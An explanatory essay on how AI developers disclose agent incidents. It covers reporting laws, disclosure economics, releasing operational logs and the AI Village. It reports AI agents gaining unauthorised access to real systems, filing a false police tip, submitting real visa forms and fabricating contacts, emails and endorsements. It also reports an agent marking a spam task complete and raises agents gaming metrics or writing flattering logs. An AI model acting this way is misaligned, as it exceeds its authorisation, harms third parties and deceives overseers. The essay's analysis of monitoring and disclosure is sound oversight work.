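The company also withheld the names of nearly all the organisations, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked it to. For the same reason, it gave less detail about each case. These are good reasons, but the omissions make the cases harder to verify. The Philadelphia case is the easiest to verify because the police identified themselves and found the tip in their own records.

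Anthropic had disclosed more a month earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation. The company released the log of one run and gave METR wide access to investigate. It also published how many logs it had searched, which allows at least three calculations:

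| Logs searched | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 security-test logs with possible internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| About 481 million logs of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| The 9.2 million of those with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |

The rate of 1 in 120 million is the least informative, because most of those runs gave Claude no chance to enter anyone's systems. The first row is closer to the risk in security tests, but it omits a set of logs that Anthropic's first search missed. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and the logs contained the fourth incident, from January. Even 1 in 47,000 may greatly understate how often Claude goes too far when it is attacking something and is actually online.

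The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a Wilson interval of about 11% to 35%). This isn't a rate for ordinary use, and "unsanctioned actions" is a broader category than unauthorised access, but readers know what happened in all 43 runs.

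In its largest search, Anthropic used Claude to read the 9.2 million flagged logs. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how many incidents Claude would miss. If Claude had only a 50% chance of catching each incident, it would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so at 95% confidence the result rules out only detection rates below about 47%. Anthropic could measure the detection rate better by planting several hundred invented incidents among the logs and counting how many Claude found.

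Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the October disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce would benefit from such a requirement, but the September search supports his argument because Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for an outsider.

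### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to incidents. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

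1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

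A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

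New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only developers above the $500 million threshold. As amended, it largely follows California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no other state has required this before.

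The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
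- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which Anthropic has signed, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining harms.

The public sees few of these reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information, once a year from 2027. New York's reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which is to issue its own annual reports. Reports under the European code go to the AI Office in confidence. The frameworks that companies publish describe how they plan to handle incidents but don't disclose the incidents they have had.

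### The Philadelphia case under each law

| Law | Would the tip have been reportable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No injury or catastrophic harm, and Claude did not deceive its developer to evade controls |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Not yet in force, and much the same definitions |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Almost certainly not | Not yet in force, and similarly aimed at severe risks |
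| EU AI Act and code of practice | Very probably not | No serious harm, and the tip identified nobody |

It is unclear whether California's law applies to Claude Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic has not published how much computing it used to train the model. The outcome under European law depends most on the facts. If Claude had described a real person to a European police force and officers had arrested that person, Anthropic might have had to consider whether someone's fundamental rights had been breached.

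If the tip had been reportable and Anthropic's knowledge dates from 28 September, its notice to the police nine days later would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by six days. Neither deadline would have covered the 72 days before the discovery, which were the larger part of what the police complained about. The laws require a report to the state, so a developer could comply without telling the police department.

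The four break-ins that Anthropic reported in July and September seem to fall outside California's definition too. Claude entered other organisations' systems without permission, but Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or damage approaching $1 billion. The European code comes closer to covering them because it mentions cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, although a company could dispute whether a given break-in was serious.

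The White House may want companies to report much milder events. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. Cross says the administration's new AI task force then told companies that disclosing unauthorised agent behaviour immediately was "not optional". If so, the demand would cover the Philadelphia tip, but it is not a statute that defines an incident and sets a deadline and a fine.

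With a low reporting threshold, a state office that hears about every unwanted form submission could overlook the report of a stolen model, and small errors are too numerous to investigate one by one. But a high threshold can exclude near misses, which can reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm. The mistake that put Claude online during security tests was worth knowing about even though nobody was hurt.

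These laws do little about ordinary performance claims. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires developers to publish a new model's intended uses, but not how often the model succeeds at them. Suppose a company advertises that its agent completes 90% of office tasks when it completes 50%, and the agent also deletes a customer's files once in every thousand runs. The state laws would not normally require an incident report for either problem. Customers would have to rely on consumer protection law, and someone would first have to discover the problems. Illinois's auditors could help if they examine how a company searches for failures, but the Illinois law mainly covers safety rather than product performance.

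### Why a careful company can look worse

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks as well as on how its models behave. If N incidents really happened, the company searches a share c of its logs, its search catches a share s of the incidents there, and it publishes a share d of what it finds, the expected number of published incidents is

N × c × s × d.

Two companies could each have 100 incidents, spread evenly through their logs, and report very different numbers. If the first searched half its logs, caught 80% of the incidents in them and published all it caught, it would report 40. If the second used the same method on 5% of its logs, it would report 4. A third company that never searched would report none. The first company would appear ten times as dangerous as the second, although their models behaved equally badly.

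In 2026, Anthropic reported three break-ins in July, a fourth in September and several milder kinds of misconduct in October. The fourth break-in had happened in January and the Philadelphia tip in July, so the growing list partly reflects a wider search rather than worse behaviour. Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and Google did not make this public until The Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny. Google says the model stopped each time. Ranking the two companies by the number of incidents on their own websites would reward Google for disclosing less.

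The reporting deadlines add to the problem because they start when a company learns of an incident. A company that does not search its logs may never have to file a report. SB 53 limits this somewhat by making large developers publish how they identify critical incidents and then follow their own frameworks, but developers can promise very little in those frameworks. Car makers are less able to avoid learning of incidents, since a crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and witnesses. By contrast, the Philadelphia tip left an anonymous entry in a spam folder, which the police had no reason to connect with Anthropic.

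Confidential reports partly remove the penalty for candour, because a company can tell a regulator about a failure without publicity that would help its competitors. The public then has to trust the regulator to notice when a company reports suspiciously few failures. Companies could make public counts fairer by giving the size and sensitivity of each search. In the example above, dividing each count, 40 and 4, by its own c × s gives 100 in both cases.

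## Should developers publish their operational data?

Economists have argued that companies with good products will disclose how those products perform even if no law requires it, because they gain by proving their quality. Buyers can then assume the worst about companies that stay silent. Economists call this "unraveling", and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces the idea to a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom.

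Suppose three companies each sell one agent, and the agents have quality 1, 2 and 3. Each company knows the quality of its own agent, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If all three stay silent, buyers pay the average, which is 2. The company with quality 3 can get 3 by revealing it, so it does.
2. Buyers now know that a silent company has quality 1 or 2, and they pay 1.5. The company with quality 2 reveals it and gets 2.
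3. Only the worst company is still silent, and buyers pay it 1.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that the same reasoning works for a single seller. If a seller who cannot lie says that a box holds "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

### Why silence persists

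The argument depends on conditions that AI companies often don't meet. Sellers must tell the truth, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* says this requires strong laws against fraud. Buyers must also be able to check what sellers tell them. Anyone can count the oranges in a box, another of Grossman's examples, but a customer can't recount the successes in a developer's private logs.

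Disclosure must also be free. If it cost 0.75 in the example above, the company with quality 3 would still reveal its quality and keep 2.25. The company with quality 2 would keep only 1.25 if it revealed its quality, less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent. Two of the three companies would then stay silent, and the worst would be overpaid.

Buyers also have to know that the developer has the information. A developer may never have measured how often its agent succeeds, so its silence is weaker evidence of a bad result. And buyers have to agree on what counts as better, because a developer that doesn't know its audience's preferences may find it safest to publish nothing. For example, records of an agent that rarely asks for permission might appeal to a small startup but worry a bank.

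Even when these conditions hold, buyers have to draw the right conclusion when a developer withholds data. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory experiment with pairs of players. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or withhold it, but could not lie. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more when the guess was accurate. In theory, receivers should treat a withheld number as a 1, so senders should reveal any higher number.

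Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of a withheld number unless they got repeated feedback. Senders were right on average about how receivers would act, so withholding was often sensible. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 whenever a number is withheld, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. The withheld numbers are then 1s and 2s, and if these are equally common, receivers guess one point too high on average.

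The result about feedback is relevant to AI, although a laboratory game with a few possible numbers is much simpler than choosing software. A business that uses an agent every day soon learns what the launch video left out, while an investor or lawmaker who watches the same video may get no such feedback for years. VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

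Grossman also suggested a solution for qualities that are hard to describe or check, such as how well a car is built: the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which would be expensive for the maker of a bad car. An AI company could similarly charge only for tasks that the customer accepts. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the car, whereas an agent's success also depends on the customer's task and instructions. A company that charged this way might attract the customers with the hardest tasks.

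### The case for release

Released records let outsiders check a developer's claims, as programmers did when they tried to compile Cursor's browser. They can also reveal failures that the developer's own monitoring misses. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 62,557 of them as containing a failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and only 12% were clearly visible failures. A company that relied on users' complaints and corrections would therefore miss most failures.

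The share of invisible failures depends on how one interprets people who leave without comment. The most common invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly. In conversations where the user wrote more than once, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had GPT-5.4 label a sample, and its labels for whether a conversation had failed, and how visibly, matched Claude's 94% of the time. But both models were using the same summary of signals, such as whether the user seemed frustrated, and agreement fell to 86% when they used the conversations alone.

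Outsiders can use released logs to compare products too. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) collected 345,667 run logs from 21 benchmarks that publish them in full, then analysed a sample covering 80 models and 50 harnesses. It found stable differences in behaviour between models after controlling for task and harness. A buyer could use this kind of comparison to choose a model for a particular job, although agents may behave differently on customers' work than on benchmarks.

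Buyers and lawmakers need rates as well as examples. A hospital considering an AI agent would want to know how often the agent fails at hospital paperwork. A legislator deciding whether companies should report unwanted form submissions needs to know whether such submissions happen once in a thousand runs or once in ten million.

### Objections and partial forms of release

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, so the usual proposals are to release only part of the data or to share it only with some people.

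| Partial release | Objections it mainly meets | What it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Privacy, trade secrets, security | Outsiders can't check the figures, and the company chooses the measures |
| Random sample of logs | Cost | Privacy of the people in the sample; rare failures may not appear |
| Logs from consenting users | Users' privacy | Other people in the logs; volunteers may be unusual |
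| Delayed release | Trade secrets, flaws that someone can fix | The data describe older systems |
| Access for vetted researchers | Privacy, security, rivals' training | Leaks; the company usually decides who gets in |
| Outside audit | Privacy, trade secrets, manipulation of measures | The public has to trust the auditor; legal liability |

Privacy is the most serious objection to publishing customers' logs, which can contain medical details, passwords and unreleased code. Removing names may not prevent a colleague from recognising a project or a patient. Aggregate statistics, such as those from Anthropic's Clio system, avoid most of this problem. WildChat relied on consent instead, giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details. But users can't consent on behalf of a client whose email they paste in. People with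 sensitive work also had good reason to do it elsewhere, so WildChat is a poor guide to how well ChatGPT handled such work.

Logs can also give away trade secrets, such as a harness's instructions, and rivals can train their own models on an agent's output. Contracts help, though mainly against honest rivals. Delaying publication also helps, because a year-old harness is less useful to a competitor, but the evidence goes out of date. Potts and Sudhof knew of no public data comparable to WildChat for the latest models, so they had four newer models answer 2,000 WildChat prompts. Failures were much less common, but most were still invisible. This method covers only single replies, because nobody knows what the original users would have written next.

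Publishing the log of a successful break-in can show others how to repeat it. If the weakness was in a website, the developer can wait to publish the log until the owner has fixed it. A way around a model's own safeguards may keep working on later models, so it is safer to share logs that reveal one only with vetted researchers.

Publishing failures can invite lawsuits, and no partial form of release fully prevents this, since a court may order a company to hand over even an auditor's confidential report. But a court can also demand logs that the company never published, so secrecy mainly makes it harder for injured people to discover that they have a claim. Avoiding valid claims is a poor reason to withhold evidence of real harm, although the cost of answering unfounded claims is a fair concern. Lawmakers could reduce penalties for companies that report failures promptly, which would also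 give companies less reason to avoid looking for incidents.

Storing logs takes little effort compared with reading them and removing private details. *Transect* (Pilditch and Voudouris, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them would take a person about 650 hours. The researchers' software divides a long run into phases so that a reader can find the parts worth checking.

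A random sample reduces the burden further. With 400 sessions, a company or auditor can estimate a success rate to within about five percentage points, even if there are millions of sessions. The sample is much less useful for rare events. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions, there is a 96% chance that a sample of 400 contains none (0.9999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96). Someone other than the developer should draw the sample, because the developer could draw several and release only the best.

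Critics with access to a million logs can cherry-pick an appalling one, just as developers can cherry-pick a brilliant one. Pilditch and Voudouris warn that analysts who use language models to help read logs still have considerable freedom in how they interpret the logs, which makes results harder to reproduce. Critics should therefore also say how many logs they searched and what they were looking for.

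Companies will try to improve any number that affects sales. A company that sells a coding agent could raise the share of the agent's changes that get merged by having it decline difficult requests. Aggregate statistics are especially easy to manipulate because the company knows in advance how outsiders will judge it. If the company releases a sample of raw logs, outsiders can devise a new measure afterwards, and an auditor can change the tests without warning. A developer could still train its agents to write logs that look good, so an audit should compare what an agent reports in its logs with the files it changed.

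Outside investigators can help correct a company's account after a failure. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike on the technical investigation, and METR and Redwood Research took on an assessment. OpenAI later updated its public account. Dubach argues that such corrections are not a failure of public reporting if companies date them, because readers can then see what changed and why.

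Together, the objections make a strong case against publishing all customer logs but a weak one against publishing basic counts. Totals like those missing from OpenAI's reports would not expose any customer or reveal how an agent works, and an auditor could check them against a random sample. Developers would still face legal liability and the temptation to improve the numbers instead of the product.

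### The AI Village

The AI Village releases nearly all of its operational data. AI Digest, a nonprofit project, has run it since April 2025. The AI agents in the village have their own computers, internet access, email accounts and a shared group chat. Staff set them a goal, usually a new one each week, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Visitors to the website can watch the agents' chat, actions and memories live or replay them later. By August 2026 the main village had 27 agents, each running on a different model.

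Researchers can download AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains about 1.14 million turns of computer use, with screenshots, and a dated list of changes to the harness. AI Digest withholds the harness's code and the exact prompts sent to the models. Staff review each request for access, and researchers must promise not to identify anyone or train AI systems on the data without written permission. AI Digest also removes passwords and keys, but calls this "a best-effort safety net, not a guarantee".

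Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the agents had some successes that year, when 19 models worked on 16 goals. With help from people in the chat, they raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After the chat was closed to the public, they recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, though it had no control group.

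The failures are at least as informative. OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents wasted more than eight hours because they believed it was real. Tekofsky reported in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that several Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements, but only a few dozen arrived because the agents had made up most of the addresses. After one charity, Heifer International, declined to use a tool the agents had built to check who qualifies for benefits, an agent described the tool in later emails as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

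In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the village's own team had not noticed any case in which an agent stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so. The team then reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did it, or about one in every 1,700 summaries. This count excludes the many false claims that agents made without stating such an intention.

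Outsiders can investigate quickly when they know what to look for. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his work. Pike was furious and posted the email online. By the next day, Willison (2025) had reconstructed the events in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* from data that the village's website sends to any visitor's browser. The agent had found Pike's address in a public code change, written the email over several short sessions and recorded the task as complete. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, although nobody had complained about it.

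AI Digest responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited emails. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* reports that agents now need staff approval before they contact people who have not written to them first. Staff otherwise send one to four steering messages in a typical week, and readers can see these messages in the group chat. Many developers' claims that an agent worked alone would be easier to assess if the developers published a similar record.

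Near-complete records can still be hard to interpret. In 2026, agents raised $510 for charity, about a quarter of the previous year's total, even though they were more capable. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the drop mainly to public interest, which fell partly because people could no longer join the chat. Someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that the agents had got worse.

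The village's data don't provide general success rates either. The village normally runs one copy of each model, with one set of memories, and agents influence each other, so one model's bad week may result from another's mistake. Tekofsky describes the events as "existence proofs", not controlled measurements. After OpenAI reported on the Hugging Face attack, the AI Village team argued that it had already seen many of the same patterns, such as agents appointing themselves leaders. The team acknowledged that it had picked these observations in hindsight, to match events it already knew about. It also said it had more data than it could process. AI Digest now offers outsiders grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to study the data.

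Companies can't simply copy this format for customers' work. The village's agents have their own accounts and pursue goals that AI Digest chose knowing the public could watch, whereas a customer's agent may be editing a contract or a patient's file. The village's emails include a notice that it publishes all conversations by default, but a law firm could not send its letters on those terms. The notice also gave Pike no choice, because the agent's records already contained his name and address when he received it. AI Digest also has no AI product to sell, so it loses little by publishing an embarrassing failure.

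A developer could still run its own agents in public on work that involves no customers, such as maintaining open-source software. A large company could afford this, since the village cost about $10,000 a month in mid-2026. It would show how the agents fail and recover over long periods, but customers would need separate figures for their own kinds of work.

### In defence of demonstrations

Demonstrations have advantages over operational data. A developer can make one in a few days, before it has any customers, whereas usage records take months to accumulate. Most people can understand a video of an agent booking a flight more easily than a table of success rates. A demonstration is also often the first public evidence of a new ability, since there is usually no benchmark for something no system could do before.

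If a developer films only one run of a system, viewers may get little idea of what its other runs were like. *Is this machine playing?*, published in October 2026, reports on 13 runs of Claude Code in a simulated world, each lasting 30 hours and starting from identical conditions. It found that the runs "diverge markedly" in which activities the agents took up and when.

Supporters of fuller disclosure therefore ask developers to publish a few facts with each demonstration. Most of what Tao, Kirgis and colleagues and others have asked for fits in a few lines. A hypothetical developer could write:

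- **Attempts:** 14, of which 3 succeeded; the video shows the fastest
- **Human help:** staff rewrote the instructions twice between attempts and did not intervene during the run shown
- **Cost:** $240 for the run shown, $3,100 for all attempts
- **System:** model version, harness version and date
- **Earlier work:** two similar programs are public, and the agent had internet access
- **Log:** complete for the run shown, with passwords removed

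A standard list would make omissions easier to notice, though viewers would still have to trust the developer's count of attempts unless an auditor checked it. The receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment knew the sender had a number and was withholding it, and many still guessed too high. People watching a launch video may not even realise there is a number of attempts to ask about. A blank next to "Attempts" would at least prompt them to ask.
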